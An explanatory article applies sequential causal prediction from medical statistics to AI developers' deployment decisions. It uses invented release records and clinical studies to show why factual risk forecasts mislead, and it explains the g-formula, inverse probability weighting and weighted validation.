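# Sequential causal prediction for decisions to deploy, pause or retrain AI systems

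## Why an ordinary risk forecast misleads a release decision

Sequential causal prediction is a branch of medical statistics for forecasting risk when people can act on the forecast and act again later. For example, a doctor usually estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack to decide whether to prescribe a drug, and faces the same choice at the patient's next visit. A single risk estimate is of little use for that choice, because the doctor needs to know the risk if the patient starts the drug and the risk if the patient goes without it. *Risk-based decision making* (Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2023) defines the risks to forecast when such choices recur.

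An AI developer considering a release is in much the same position. It has a version, which is the system as it stands after a particular round of training and with particular safeguards. At a decision moment, when the developer makes or reconsiders its choice, it can deploy the version, pause (hold the version back, or withdraw it if it is already in use) or retrain, which produces a new version and a new choice. A strategy is a specified course of action from a decision moment onwards, so "release openly and leave the system in place for a year" and "release openly but withdraw at the first sign of misuse" are different strategies. The developer wants to know how likely an incident, the harmful event it fears, is to occur before a certain date, the prediction horizon.

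The ordinary way to forecast a system's risk is to count how many similar past systems had an incident. In an invented record of 200 systems, evaluators gave each system a hazard score of high or low, and its developer then chose between open release to anyone and restricted release to a small vetted group.

| Hazard score | Release | Systems | Incidents | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
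| High | Restricted | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| High | Open | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Low | Restricted | 0 | none possible | unknown |
| Low | Open | 100 | 12 | 12% |

Ten of the 100 systems with high hazard scores had an incident, as did 12 of the 100 with low scores. From these counts, a forecaster correctly reports risks of 10% and 12%. But a developer that uses these figures to decide on open release will conclude that a high-hazard system is, if anything, safer to release. Among the systems that developers released openly, 30% of the high scorers and 12% of the low scorers had an incident.

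The high scorers look safe because developers restricted four out of five of them. Their 10% risk is an average over usual practice, meaning what decision-makers do when nobody prescribes a decision. It combines the 5% risk for restricted systems with the 30% risk for unrestricted ones: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If developers had restricted only half of the high scorers, the average would have been 17.5%, even though the systems themselves were no more dangerous.

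### Potential outcomes and the three assumptions

Some notation helps to keep the two kinds of risk apart. Write X for the hazard score, A for the action the developer took, and Y = 1 if an incident occurred before the horizon. Write Y(a) for the potential outcome, the outcome that would occur if the developer followed strategy a. Each system in the record has two potential outcomes, Y(open) and Y(restricted), and nobody ever observes both. The forecaster's count is the factual risk, the frequency of the outcome among similar past cases as people in fact handled them:

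P(Y = 1 | X = x)

The developer needs the risk under a strategy, the probability of an incident if it followed that strategy, given what it knows at the decision moment:

P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x)

An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate. The risk under the recorded practice and the risk under a strategy are different estimands, so more data on the same practice only makes the 10% estimate more precise. Estimating the risk under a strategy from the record requires three assumptions about how the record came about.

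Consistency links potential outcomes to recorded ones by assuming that if A = a, then Y = Y(a). For an openly released system, the recorded outcome, incident or no incident, is the one the strategy "open release" would have produced. This assumption fails when the label is vague. If some of the 80 restricted systems went to ten laboratories under contract and others to any company willing to pay, then "restricted release" covered more than one strategy, and the 5% averages their incident rates.

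Exchangeability requires that, given the recorded history, the action taken is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

P(Y(a) = 1 | A = a, X = x) = P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x)

The 30% estimate assumes that the 20 high scorers released openly were as dangerous as the 80 that were not. Suppose instead that developers chose those 20 because testers had a good impression of them that nobody recorded. If 40% of the other 80 would have had an incident under open release, the risk for high scorers as a group is 38%, so 30% is too low. Without any assumption about the 80, the risk can only be placed between 6% (if none of them would have had an incident) and 86% (if all of them would). The same problem arises if the hazard score itself is missing from the record. Restricted systems then have an incident rate of 5% and open ones 15%, a gap of 10 percentage points, compared with 25 among high scorers alone.

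*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) describes exchangeability as often the hardest of the three conditions to satisfy. The data cannot confirm that it holds. In the simplest case the paper discusses, doctors are said to have chosen treatment based only on the patient's initial characteristics, and the paper notes that only the people who made those decisions can verify this.

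Positivity requires that every strategy under comparison had some chance of being followed in every kind of case:

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

No developer restricted a low scorer, so the record has no information on the risk of a low scorer under restricted release. Statistical software will still produce an estimate, but the estimate depends on the formula the analyst chooses. It is 2% if the formula assumes that restriction divides the risk by six, as it did among high scorers. It is 1.6% if restriction is assumed to multiply the odds by the same factor as among high scorers, and minus 13% if it is assumed to lower the risk by the same 25 percentage points.

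Where all three assumptions hold, the risk under a strategy equals a frequency that anyone can count:

P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x) = P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x)

Exchangeability allows the analyst to look only at cases that received action a, consistency allows the observed outcomes to stand in for the potential ones, and positivity ensures that such cases exist. Under these assumptions, the 30% and 12% in the table can be read as risks under open release. Both estimates are still subject to sampling error. The 30% comes from six incidents in 20 systems, for which a standard 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%.

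When decisions recur, the assumptions have to hold at each one, given the history up to that point. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, screened about 5,000 health papers and found 13 with a usable method. Ten used only observational records, and all ten relied on these three assumptions. The other three papers also used information from experiments.

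### Patients who look safe because doctors treated them

The high scorers' 10% has a well-known parallel in medicine. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict death from pneumonia, hoping to find low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. One model gave patients who also had asthma a low risk. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) reports that the hospital's policy was to admit these patients directly to intensive care, which the model's builders had originally overlooked. Intensive care lowered their risk, as restricted release did for the high scorers. If doctors had sent them home because of the prediction, they would probably have done worse than predicted, and worse than before the model existed.

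*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) presents this case as one of several "causal blind spots". It points out that researchers derive most clinical prediction models from records in which some patients had already received the treatment the model is meant to help doctors decide on. Researchers deal with this in three common ways, and the article argues that each encourages doctors to read the prediction as what would happen if they gave or withheld the treatment, which it does not estimate.

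Researchers can ignore treatment when they build a prediction model, as the pneumonia researchers did. The model then estimates risk "under current care", and the estimate is valid only as long as clinicians keep treating patients as before. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that such an estimate misleads whether it is low or high. A patient's risk may be low because of the treatment, so a low estimate is no reason to withhold that treatment. A high estimate doesn't show that more aggressive treatment would help, because the model doesn't predict the risk under that treatment.

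Researchers can also include treatment as a model input that a doctor can switch on and off. The PREDICT model, built on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates five-year cardiovascular risk in this way. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gives 15%, which falls to 11% if the medication entry is changed to "no". The difference probably arises because people on the medication had an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, which raises their risk and which the model leaves out, so it isn't evidence that stopping the medication would lower her risk. A model of AI incidents with an entry for "has a misuse filter" could mislead in the same way if developers fit filters mainly to the systems that worry them.

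Such an entry can mislead because of what the model includes, as well as what it leaves out. In a study of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, smokers appeared to have a lower hazard of dying from COVID-19 than non-smokers. The model adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so its estimate for smoking probably excluded part of the harm. The study had warned against a causal reading, yet France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies. The selection of people to study can also mislead. Among heart patients, obesity is associated with lower mortality, perhaps because patients who developed heart disease without being obese did so for a more serious reason.

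Restricting the data to patients who had the treatment, or to those who did not, has the same weakness, because doctors chose who would be in each group. A review of models for patients on a heart-lung support machine found 58 studies, all of which included only patients already on the machine. In 11 of them, the stated main aim was to help decide whom to put on it. The AI counterpart is to study only the 20 high scorers that were openly released, which works only if they were exchangeable with the other 80.

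The causal explanations in the article are reconstructions. Van Geloven and colleagues mostly write that a mechanism "could" or "likely" explains an odd result, and they do not measure how often such misreadings have harmed patients. But their recommendation does not depend on the details of any one case. They recommend stating each model's estimand, including the treatment conditions under which its predictions hold, and limiting its population to patients for whom every option is possible and a decision is necessary. Under that rule, a comparison of open and restricted release should exclude low-scoring AI systems, at least until a developer restricts one.

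### Treatment begun after the prediction

Patients who go untreated today may start treatment next year, and this can distort a forecast even if nobody in the data was on treatment at the start. Statisticians call this treatment drop-in. The standard example is QRISK3, a model that doctors in the United Kingdom use to decide whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins. Its developers excluded everyone already taking statins and followed the rest for up to ten years, during which many began to take them. A patient may therefore have a low ten-year risk score because similar patients started statins a few months into the follow-up.

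Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, separate two risks that a doctor could easily take for one. With treatment coded as 0 for none, A₀ for treatment now, and A₁ to A_K for treatment at later dates, they are:

- P(Y(A₀ = 0) = 1 | X₀), the risk with no treatment now, whatever happens later;
- P(Y(A₀ = 0, A₁ = 0, …, A_K = 0) = 1 | X₀), the risk with no treatment now or later.

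Sperrin and colleagues argue that a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs the risk with no treatment now or later, because a forecast that allows for later treatment can give false reassurance. The untreated risk is also harder to estimate. Keeping only patients who never started treatment favors those whose health held up. Adjusting for later cholesterol readings removes some of the drug's benefit, which works through cholesterol, and a doctor does not have those readings on the day of the forecast. Sperrin and colleagues instead reweight patients by how probable their treatment was, given their history, so that later treatment no longer depends on later health. In their simulations, the usual approaches underestimated the untreated risk in every scenario, and the reweighted model did not.

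How far apart the answers can lie is clear from the 2020 paper by van Geloven and colleagues. They followed 2,045 Dutch patients from the start of dialysis, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis they estimated:

- a 59% to 62% risk of dying within ten years if nobody received transplants;
- about 43% with transplants as available in recent years;
- about 34% for dying before a transplant;
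- a 5% chance of being alive after ten years without having had one.

All four estimates are for the same patient, and they differ because each answers a different question. The model uses only age and type of dialysis as predictors and, according to the paper, is not fit for the clinic, but its limitations do not explain the spread.

Drop-in also occurs in AI releases, when developers withdraw systems they have already released. Suppose that developers withdrew 40 of the 100 low scorers within weeks, after complaints. The 12% is then the risk of releasing a system and withdrawing it as developers usually do. A developer that publishes its system's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies, so 12% is probably too low for that developer. Counting incidents only among the 60 systems that stayed up would not correct the estimate, because those systems drew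 fewer complaints.

The error from ignoring future treatment can be small. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, studied 1.68 million people in England, about 238,000 of whom began statins during follow-up. They used the 25% risk reduction found in clinical trials to estimate what the risk would have been without statins. At age 65, the average ten-year risk rose from 17.3% to 18.5% for men and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women. Few people crossed the treatment threshold as a result, so the effect on decisions was slight. Sperrin and colleagues, commenting on the study in 2021, call the approach promising but note that it used the same 25% to build and check the model, so the check could not reveal a mistake in that figure.

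A rough rule explains why factual and untreated risk differ little in the statin example but a lot in the invented record. If a share s of cases receives a treatment that cuts risk by a fraction r, the factual risk is about (1 − s × r) times the untreated risk. In the English data, about one in seven people began statins, many of them years into the follow-up, and r was a quarter. Among the high scorers in the invented record, s was 0.8 and r was five-sixths, so the factual risk was a third of the untreated risk, 10% instead of 30%. Factual risk misleads most where decision-makers already intervene often and effectively, as one would hope they do with dangerous AI systems.

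### Accuracy and better decisions

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can mislead a release decision. In the invented example, 10% of systems with a 10% forecast have an incident, as do 12% of those with a 12% forecast. Suppose a developer adopts the rule "open release if the forecast is below 11%". The developer then releases the high scorers openly and restricts the low scorers. If the 30% incident rate for high scorers under open release is right, the next 100 high scorers will produce about 30 incidents, compared with 10 under usual practice.

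*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to an unstated assumption in outcome models that doctors will keep making decisions as they always have, even though the models are introduced to change those decisions. Larger datasets and more flexible algorithms do not remove this assumption, and neither does testing a model on new patients if doctors treat them in the old way.

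Even a test in which doctors use the model can miss the harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a model that correctly predicts short survival for lung cancer patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors respond by withholding palliative radiotherapy from these patients as futile. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these patients lose the most from going without it. They die sooner than they would have with treatment, and the model passes the test because it predicted their early deaths.

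Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem based on a similar example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it (ties count half). In an invented example, half the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them are alive at six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast tumours, and 40% of them are alive at six months if treated and 20% if not. While doctors treat everyone, the AUC is 0.60. Once they stop treating the fast tumours, survival in that group halves and the AUC rises to 0.71. Conversely, a model that directs help to the right people can lose accuracy, because the people it flagged as at risk come to no harm.

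They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then either doctors changed no decisions or they changed them only where treatment has no effect. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, one treatment, and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody. They leave richer settings to later work. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that an accurate model isn't necessarily beneficial, and the cause, the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts (performativity), is not limited to hospitals.

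Some users need the factual risk. Sperrin and colleagues observe that people sometimes base decisions on a risk without trying to change it, as when a family in palliative care wants to know what to expect. An insurer setting aside reserves for next year's AI incidents, with no say over releases, would be in the same position as long as developers kept to their usual practice. A developer is in a different position because its own decision is one of the causes of the outcome.

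The most direct test of whether a model improves decisions is a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians get access to the model and compare outcomes for all the patients. In their 2024 paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to build an ordinary model and try it out when such a trial is cheap. When a trial would be costly, impractical or unethical, they prefer models that predict the outcome under each option, because the effect of using such a model can be foreseen before anyone uses it. A developer deciding whether to release a single hazardous system has no groups to randomise, so it must rely on forecasts under each option and the assumptions those forecasts require.

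## Forecasting risk under stated strategies

A hospital team caring for a woman in labour can perform a caesarean section now, or let labour continue and reconsider in an hour. Luijken and colleagues use this decision as their running example. They think it can be more useful for a prediction model to report the risk under each option than to recommend one, because the people concerned can then choose.

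### Informing a decision or prescribing one

Statisticians can also compute an optimal rule for choosing the next action from a patient's history so far. The rule is optimal relative to a utility function, which scores how good or bad each outcome is. Luijken and colleagues point out that this function determines what the rule recommends, and that finding one is often difficult.

Suppose a model forecasts that a caesarean now carries a 2% risk of serious harm to the child and a 3% risk to the mother, while a vaginal delivery carries 3% and 1%. A woman who weighs both harms equally will prefer the vaginal delivery, with a total of 4% against 5%, while one who considers harm to the child three times as bad will prefer the caesarean. Both women can use the same forecasts, but a model that issued a recommendation would need a fixed weighting of the two harms, so its advice would be wrong for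 one of them.

People's values also change, sometimes during the course of treatment. When they do, the forecast stands and the recommendation has to be computed again.

An optimal rule also gives its optimal result only if people follow it at every later stage, and Luijken and colleagues expect doctors to hesitate before committing to an algorithm's advice several decisions ahead. A rule might recommend waiting because it calls for a caesarean at the first warning sign. If the next shift doesn't follow the rule, waiting may have been the worse choice. A forecaster can report the risk of waiting both if the next shift follows the rule and if it doesn't, so the team can see how much the risk depends on the next shift.

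Either case requires forecasting. To find the best rule, an algorithm has to evaluate the candidates, and Luijken and colleagues note that it can do this using the risk of harm under each one.

Reporting risks still leaves some value judgments in the model. In the childbirth case, Luijken and colleagues forecast a combined outcome that counts a mother's death and her admission to intensive care equally. They acknowledge that separate risks might be more helpful for weighing the mother's health against the child's.

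Somebody also has to choose which options to show. If a caesarean can be done at any one of 72 hours or not at all, there are 73 fixed schedules. If doctors could start and stop a treatment every hour, there would be 2⁷², and rules that respond to new readings would add many more. Nobody can compare that many forecasts at a bedside, whereas an algorithm can at least search through them. The case for informing is therefore strongest where a few options cover what people would seriously consider and the main disagreement is about values.

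### The five elements of an estimand

Luijken and colleagues combine advice from prediction guidelines, clinical trials and causal inference into five elements that a forecaster should specify before building a model.

| Element | What to specify | Childbirth case |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The people and the care setting in which the model will be used | Women admitted to hospital to give birth at 36 weeks or later, with a pre-existing disease or complications in pregnancy, and no planned caesarean |
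| Decision moments | When people will consult the model | The start of labour, or every hour from then on |
| Intervention options | The actions under comparison and how long each one stays fixed | Caesarean, or continuing with vaginal delivery for a stated period |
| Outcome and horizon | The harm and the time by which it counts | Stillbirth, early death of the baby, death of the mother, or intensive care for either, usually within 72 hours |
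| Predictors | The measurements that make the forecast specific to a person | Fetal heart rate, dilatation, two blood pressure readings, mother's age, previous births, history of preterm birth |

The elements of a forecast constrain one another. Predictors must be available when the team consults the model, so a heart rate from the fifth hour cannot be used in a forecast made at the start of labour. If the team will consult the model again in an hour, it may make sense to fix the action for only that hour. A team that consults it once a year needs forecasts that cover a much longer period.

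Researchers usually consider the decision a model will inform only after building the model, in an impact study that compares outcomes with and without it. Luijken and colleagues want the decision to shape the model from the start, though they still consider impact studies necessary.

Their general formula for a forecast at any decision moment is:

P(Yₕ(aₖ, …, a_K) = 1 | X̄ₖ, Yₖ = 0, Āₖ₋₁)

- k is the present decision moment. The moments run from 0 to K.
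- aₖ, …, a_K is the strategy, with one action for the present moment and one for each later moment. An action is 1 for intervening and 0 for not intervening.
- h is the prediction horizon.
- Yₕ(aₖ, …, a_K) is the potential outcome. It equals 1 if the harm would occur by h under that strategy.
- X̄ₖ is the history of the predictors, meaning every reading from moment 0 up to and including k.
- Yₖ = 0 means that the harm has not occurred yet.
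- Āₖ₋₁ is the history of the actions people took before the present moment.

The action history stops at k − 1 because the team is now choosing the action at k. The horizon h can be a fixed date, or it can move forward with the decision moment, so that h = k + w and every forecast covers a period of length w. At the first decision moment there are no earlier actions, so the formula reduces to P(Yₕ(a₀, …, a_K) = 1 | X₀).

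### Seven forecasts for one birth

In the childbirth case, k is the number of hours since labour started, and aₖ = 1 means a caesarean at hour k. The horizon is 72 hours for all but one of the estimands, because every woman should have given birth by then. Each estimand is the probability that the potential outcome in the table equals 1, given the information in the last column.

| | Strategy | Potential outcome | Known at the time |
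|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caesarean immediately | Y₇₂(a₀ = 1) | X₀ |
| 2 | Vaginal delivery throughout | Y₇₂(a₀ = 0, …, a₇₁ = 0) | X₀ |
| 3 | Vaginal delivery now, usual practice later | Y₇₂(a₀ = 0, A₁, …, A₇₁) | X₀ |
| 4 | Caesarean as soon as the fetal heart rate is abnormal | Y₇₂(d) | X₀ |
| 5 | Vaginal delivery from hour k onwards | Y₇₂(aₖ = 0, …, a₇₁ = 0) | X̄ₖ, Zₖ = 1 |
| 6 | Vaginal delivery for the next hour, usual practice later | Y₇₂(aₖ = 0, Aₖ₊₁, …, A₇₁) | X̄ₖ, Zₖ = 1 |
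| 7 | Vaginal delivery for the next hour, counting only harm in that hour | Yₖ₊₁(aₖ = 0) | X̄ₖ, Zₖ = 1 |

Immediate caesarean and vaginal delivery throughout are static strategies, which fix every action in advance. A caesarean can't be reversed, so that one action fixes the rest. Vaginal delivery throughout assumes that the team never changes course, whatever happens to the baby. Luijken and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, so they add an estimand in which the team chooses vaginal delivery now without committing to any later action.

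In that estimand, the capital letters A₁ to A₇₁ are the later actions under usual practice. This resembles an intention-to-treat comparison in a randomised trial, which groups patients by the treatment they were assigned, regardless of what they did later. The approach is close to how doctors decide, but the forecast depends on the habits of the doctors in the data.

The heart rate rule, d, is a dynamic strategy, meaning that it prescribes how to respond to later observations. It calls for a caesarean the first time the fetal heart rate stays below 110 beats per minute for three minutes or rises above 160. At the start of labour nobody knows whether or when that will happen, so the rule is fixed but the sequence of actions is unknown. The team still needs only one forecast, because it makes only one decision, which is whether to adopt the rule. Luijken and colleagues distinguish the action,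 which the team re-evaluates throughout labour, from the decision, which it does not. The forecast averages over all the courses the heart rate might take, with the team responding to each as the rule prescribes. If the team wants to be free to abandon the rule after five hours, it will face a second decision then and will need a new forecast that uses the readings up to that point.

The three hourly estimands allow for this reconsideration. They apply only when Zₖ = 1, meaning that the woman is still in labour at hour k and no harm has occurred. Women who have had a caesarean are excluded because they have no decision left to make. At k = 0, the hourly forecasts for vaginal delivery throughout and for usual practice later are the same as their counterparts at the start of labour. After that they can diverge, because the model uses new readings and because women still in labour after ten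 hours may differ from those who gave birth in five.

The last estimand ends both the strategy and the horizon at the next consultation. Luijken and colleagues suggest that an early sign of trouble, such as a lack of oxygen in the baby, might then be a more informative outcome than death or intensive care. But a short horizon, such as one hour, leaves out harm that develops later and can make a recurring risk look negligible. If waiting carries a 0.3% risk each hour, the risk over 24 hours is about 7%.

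Luijken and colleagues expect that several of the seven estimands will matter in most real problems, and that the choice will depend on the setting and on the people using the model. They do not name one as best. Their paper defines the seven risks but does not estimate any of them.

### Estimating the risks from a record

Luijken and colleagues explicitly leave two further steps out of their paper. The first is identification, which means checking whether the data and assumptions are enough to determine the estimand. The second is estimation, for which the two standard methods are the g-formula and inverse probability weighting. Both can be illustrated with invented records of 1,000 women whose readings at the start of labour were identical. For simplicity, the example has only two decision points, the start of labour and some hours later, and no harm occurs before the second.

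| First decision | Heart rate at second decision | Second decision | Women | Harmed | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean | not applicable | not applicable | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| Continue | Normal | Continue | 540 | 27 | 5% |
| Continue | Normal | Caesarean | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Continue | Abnormal | Continue | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Continue | Abnormal | Caesarean | 150 | 15 | 10% |

A forecaster wants to know the risk of harm if women continue with vaginal delivery throughout. Of the 590 women who continued at both decision points, 47 (8.0%) came to harm. This figure is too low because it underrepresents women with an abnormal heart rate. A quarter of the women who continued at the start later had one, but doctors operated on most of them, so they make up only 50 of the 590.

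The g-formula restores them to their proper share in three steps:

1. Among the 800 women who continued at the start, find how common each heart rate was. It was normal for 75% and abnormal for 25%.
2. For each heart rate, find the risk among the women who continued again. It was 5% for a normal heart rate and 40% for an abnormal one.
3. Multiply each risk by its share and add the results: 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 40% = 13.75%.

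In symbols, with X₁ for the heart rate at the second decision:

P(Y(0, 0) = 1 | X₀) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X₀, A₀ = 0, X₁ = x₁, A₁ = 0) × P(X₁ = x₁ | X₀, A₀ = 0)

The sum is over the possible values x₁. With more decision moments, the forecaster repeats this step for each one in order, finding how common each new reading is among people whose history so far matches the strategy.

Inverse probability weighting reaches the same figure from the other direction. It keeps only the women who followed the strategy and counts each of them several times over, to make up for similar women who did not:

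1. Find the probability of following the strategy at each moment, given the history. At the start it was 800 in 1,000, or 0.8. At the second decision it was 540 in 600, or 0.9, with a normal heart rate, and 50 in 200, or 0.25, with an abnormal one.
2. Multiply the probabilities along each path. This gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for a normal heart rate and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for an abnormal one.
3. Weight each woman by one divided by that product. Each woman with a normal heart rate counts as about 1.39 women, and each woman with an abnormal one as 5.
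4. Count again. The 540 women now stand for 750 and the 50 for 250, which makes up the original 1,000. The weighted number harmed is 37.5 + 100 = 137.5, or 13.75%.

The weight of 5 corrects the estimate, but it also shows that the estimate depends heavily on a few people. Fifty women account for 10 of the 13.75 percentage points. A standard 95% interval for their 40% risk runs from about 28% to 54%, and that uncertainty alone would put the estimate anywhere from about 11% to 17%.

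Sperrin and colleagues stabilise the weights by multiplying each one by the probability of the same actions given only what doctors knew at the start. In the invented record that probability is 0.59, so the weights shrink to about 0.82 and 2.95. The result is still 13.75%, but no woman now counts as more than three women. They then fit a weighted regression of the outcome on the starting predictors and the treatment at each moment. Setting every treatment in the fitted model to zero gives the untreated risk for a new patient.

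Sperrin and colleagues also discuss simpler ways to deal with later treatment. An analyst can stop counting patients when they start treatment, without weighting those who remain, but this assumes that later treatment depends only on what doctors knew at the start. In the invented record, this method would give the misleading 8.0%. An analyst can also estimate risks over very short periods in very large groups, which leaves little time for treatment to begin. But short-term risks may be of little clinical use, and extending them to the long term requires strong assumptions.

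The same five rows give the risks under the other strategies:

| Strategy | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean immediately | 14 of 200 | 7% |
| Continue now, caesarean only if the heart rate is abnormal | 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 10% | 6.25% |
| Continue now, usual practice later | 65 of 800 | 8.1% |
| Vaginal delivery throughout | 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 40% | 13.75% |

Continuing is riskier than an immediate caesarean if doctors follow their usual practice, but less risky if they commit to operating on every woman with an abnormal heart rate.

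The table also shows why a forecast that assumes usual practice fails where practice differs. Suppose a second hospital has the same kind of patients, but its doctors operate on only a quarter of the women with an abnormal heart rate, compared with three quarters in the record. The risk of continuing there is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 40%), or 11.9%. A model that reports 8.1% would understate this risk, even though it was right at the first hospital. The figures of 6.25% and 13.75% do not depend on how often doctors usually operate, so they remain correct as long as heart rates develop in the same way in both hospitals and the operation works equally well.

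With dozens of readings, hardly any two patients share a history, so analysts have to replace the counts with statistical models. The g-formula requires models of how the readings develop and how they affect the outcome, while weighting requires a model of how doctors decide. The two methods can give different results because their models can be wrong in different ways.

Both methods rest on consistency, exchangeability and positivity at each decision, and Luijken and colleagues add two cautions:

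- Forecasters choose predictors because they are available at the bedside and help to predict the outcome, and these may not be enough to make the groups comparable. The forecast in the example uses only readings from the start of labour, but estimating it requires the later heart rate as well.
- Positivity is more demanding for a personal forecast than for an average effect. People must have followed every strategy within every combination of predictors and adjustment variables, so forecasters often need more data or stronger modelling assumptions.

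### Checking forecasts when most patients did something else

To validate an ordinary forecast, researchers compare it with what happened to new patients. They cannot directly check a forecast of the risk under vaginal delivery throughout in this way, because many of the new patients will have had a caesarean. None of the 13 papers in the review by Lin and colleagues tested predictive performance under the strategies in question. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) presents a general method for testing it when outcomes can occur at any time during follow-up.

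Their method weights the validation data. Researchers follow each patient only while the patient's treatment matches the strategy. Each remaining patient receives a weight equal to one divided by the probability of having kept to the strategy so far, given their history. The weighted group then represents the whole validation population as it would be if everyone had followed the strategy. Researchers must estimate these probabilities from the validation data, since doctors there may make different treatment decisions from those in the data used to develop the model.

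Keogh and van Geloven adapt the usual performance measures to this weighted group. They assess calibration with the ratio of observed to expected risk, which is 1 when the average forecast is right, and by comparing forecasts with outcomes in ten groups from low to high risk. To see whether a model ranks patients correctly, they use versions of the AUC that allow for time. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, reflects both calibration and ranking. Its scaled version is 100% for perfect forecasts, 0% for a model that does no better than giving everyone the average risk, and negative for a model that does worse.

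Keogh and van Geloven tested the method on simulated patients, because a simulation can show outcomes that can't be observed in real data. Each of 1,000 runs had 3,000 patients, who could start treatment at any of five visits and then stayed on it. Sicker patients were more likely to start, and treatment affected later readings. For each run, they also generated two "perfect" validation sets to provide the true performance, one in which nobody received treatment and one in which everyone did from the start. By the end of follow-up, 70% of patients had the event without treatment, 62% with treatment throughout, and 66% under the simulated mixture of treatment patterns.

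They compared their method with the obvious shortcut of checking forecasts only against patients who happened to follow the strategy. These are the results for forecasts of the risk without treatment:

| Model under test | Measure | True value | Followers only | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Observed/expected ratio | 1.002 | 1.145 | 1.002 |
| Correct | AUC | 0.571 | 0.629 | 0.572 |
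| Correct | Scaled Brier score | 1.2% | −3.0% | 1.2% |
| Forecasts too high | Observed/expected ratio | 0.858 | 0.973 | 0.857 |
| Forecasts too high | AUC | 0.571 | 0.629 | 0.572 |
| Forecasts too high | Scaled Brier score | −5.4% | 1.9% | −5.4% |

The shortcut made the correct model look badly calibrated and the faulty one look nearly right. The weighted method's estimates closely matched the true values in both cases. In a third setting, the researchers fed the model inaccurate readings, and the weighted method again detected the drop in performance.

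The shortcut fails here because a patient who has the event early can no longer start treatment and always stays in the untreated group, while a patient who avoids it has more time to start treatment and leave that group. The untreated group therefore contains too many events. For treatment from the start, group membership is fixed at the first visit, before any events, and the shortcut caused much less error.

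The shortcut can also underestimate risk. In the invented labour record, the 8.0% rate among followers would make a correct forecast of 13.75% look far too high, because doctors had removed most of the women with abnormal heart rates from that group. No standard correction would work in both cases.

Keogh and van Geloven also tested the weighted method in simulations that violated its assumptions. In some, almost every patient of a certain kind started treatment. In others, the weights left out the readings that had guided treatment or used the wrong formula. The weighted method then gave biased results, most clearly for calibration. It was still closer to the truth than the shortcut in 58 of 64 comparisons, and in 52 of 64 in a second set of simulations with stronger treatment effects. These results are a reason to prefer it to the shortcut, but they don't show that its errors are small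 when the assumptions fail.

They then applied it to real data on 43,190 people who joined the US liver transplant waiting list between 2014 and 2019. They forecast the three-year risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, under two strategies: a transplant now, and no transplant now or later. They used 70% of the data to build the models and 30% to check them.

| Strategy | Mean forecast risk | Observed/expected ratio | AUC | Scaled Brier score |
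|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transplant | 54.1% | 0.983 | 0.781 | 66.8% |
| Transplant now | 11.7% | 1.060 | 0.552 | 12.0% |

The average forecasts were close to the weighted outcomes under both strategies. The models distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients much better when forecasting outcomes without a transplant than with one, where the AUC of 0.552 was little better than chance. They can help someone allocating an organ identify the patients in most danger without it, but are much less useful for identifying who will do best with it. Even the forecasts without a transplant were somewhat too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk patients.

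The check was less independent than a 70/30 split suggests. Patients on the waiting list entered the data repeatedly, at 90-day intervals, and Keogh and van Geloven split these entries rather than the patients. The waiting-list data covered 37,210 people in the set used to build the models and 24,228 in the set used to check them, so at least 18,000 people must have been in both. A test on another country's waiting list would be more demanding.

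More fundamentally, any such validation depends on weights that are correct only if the data include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If doctors in both datasets relied on the same kind of unrecorded impression of their patients, the model and the check can share the same error, and the check will then miss it.

Validation also requires people who followed the strategy. In the main simulations, an average of 1,980 patients per run had the event. After the researchers stopped follow-up at each departure from the strategy, 1,122 events remained for checking the untreated forecasts and 534 for checking forecasts under treatment from the start. Keogh and van Geloven advise forecasters to consider only strategies that enough people in the validation data followed, and suggest that a looser, more practical description of a strategy may increase that number. But a looser description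 also covers a wider range of courses of action, which makes the consistency assumption harder to defend.

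## The risks to forecast before deploying, pausing or retraining

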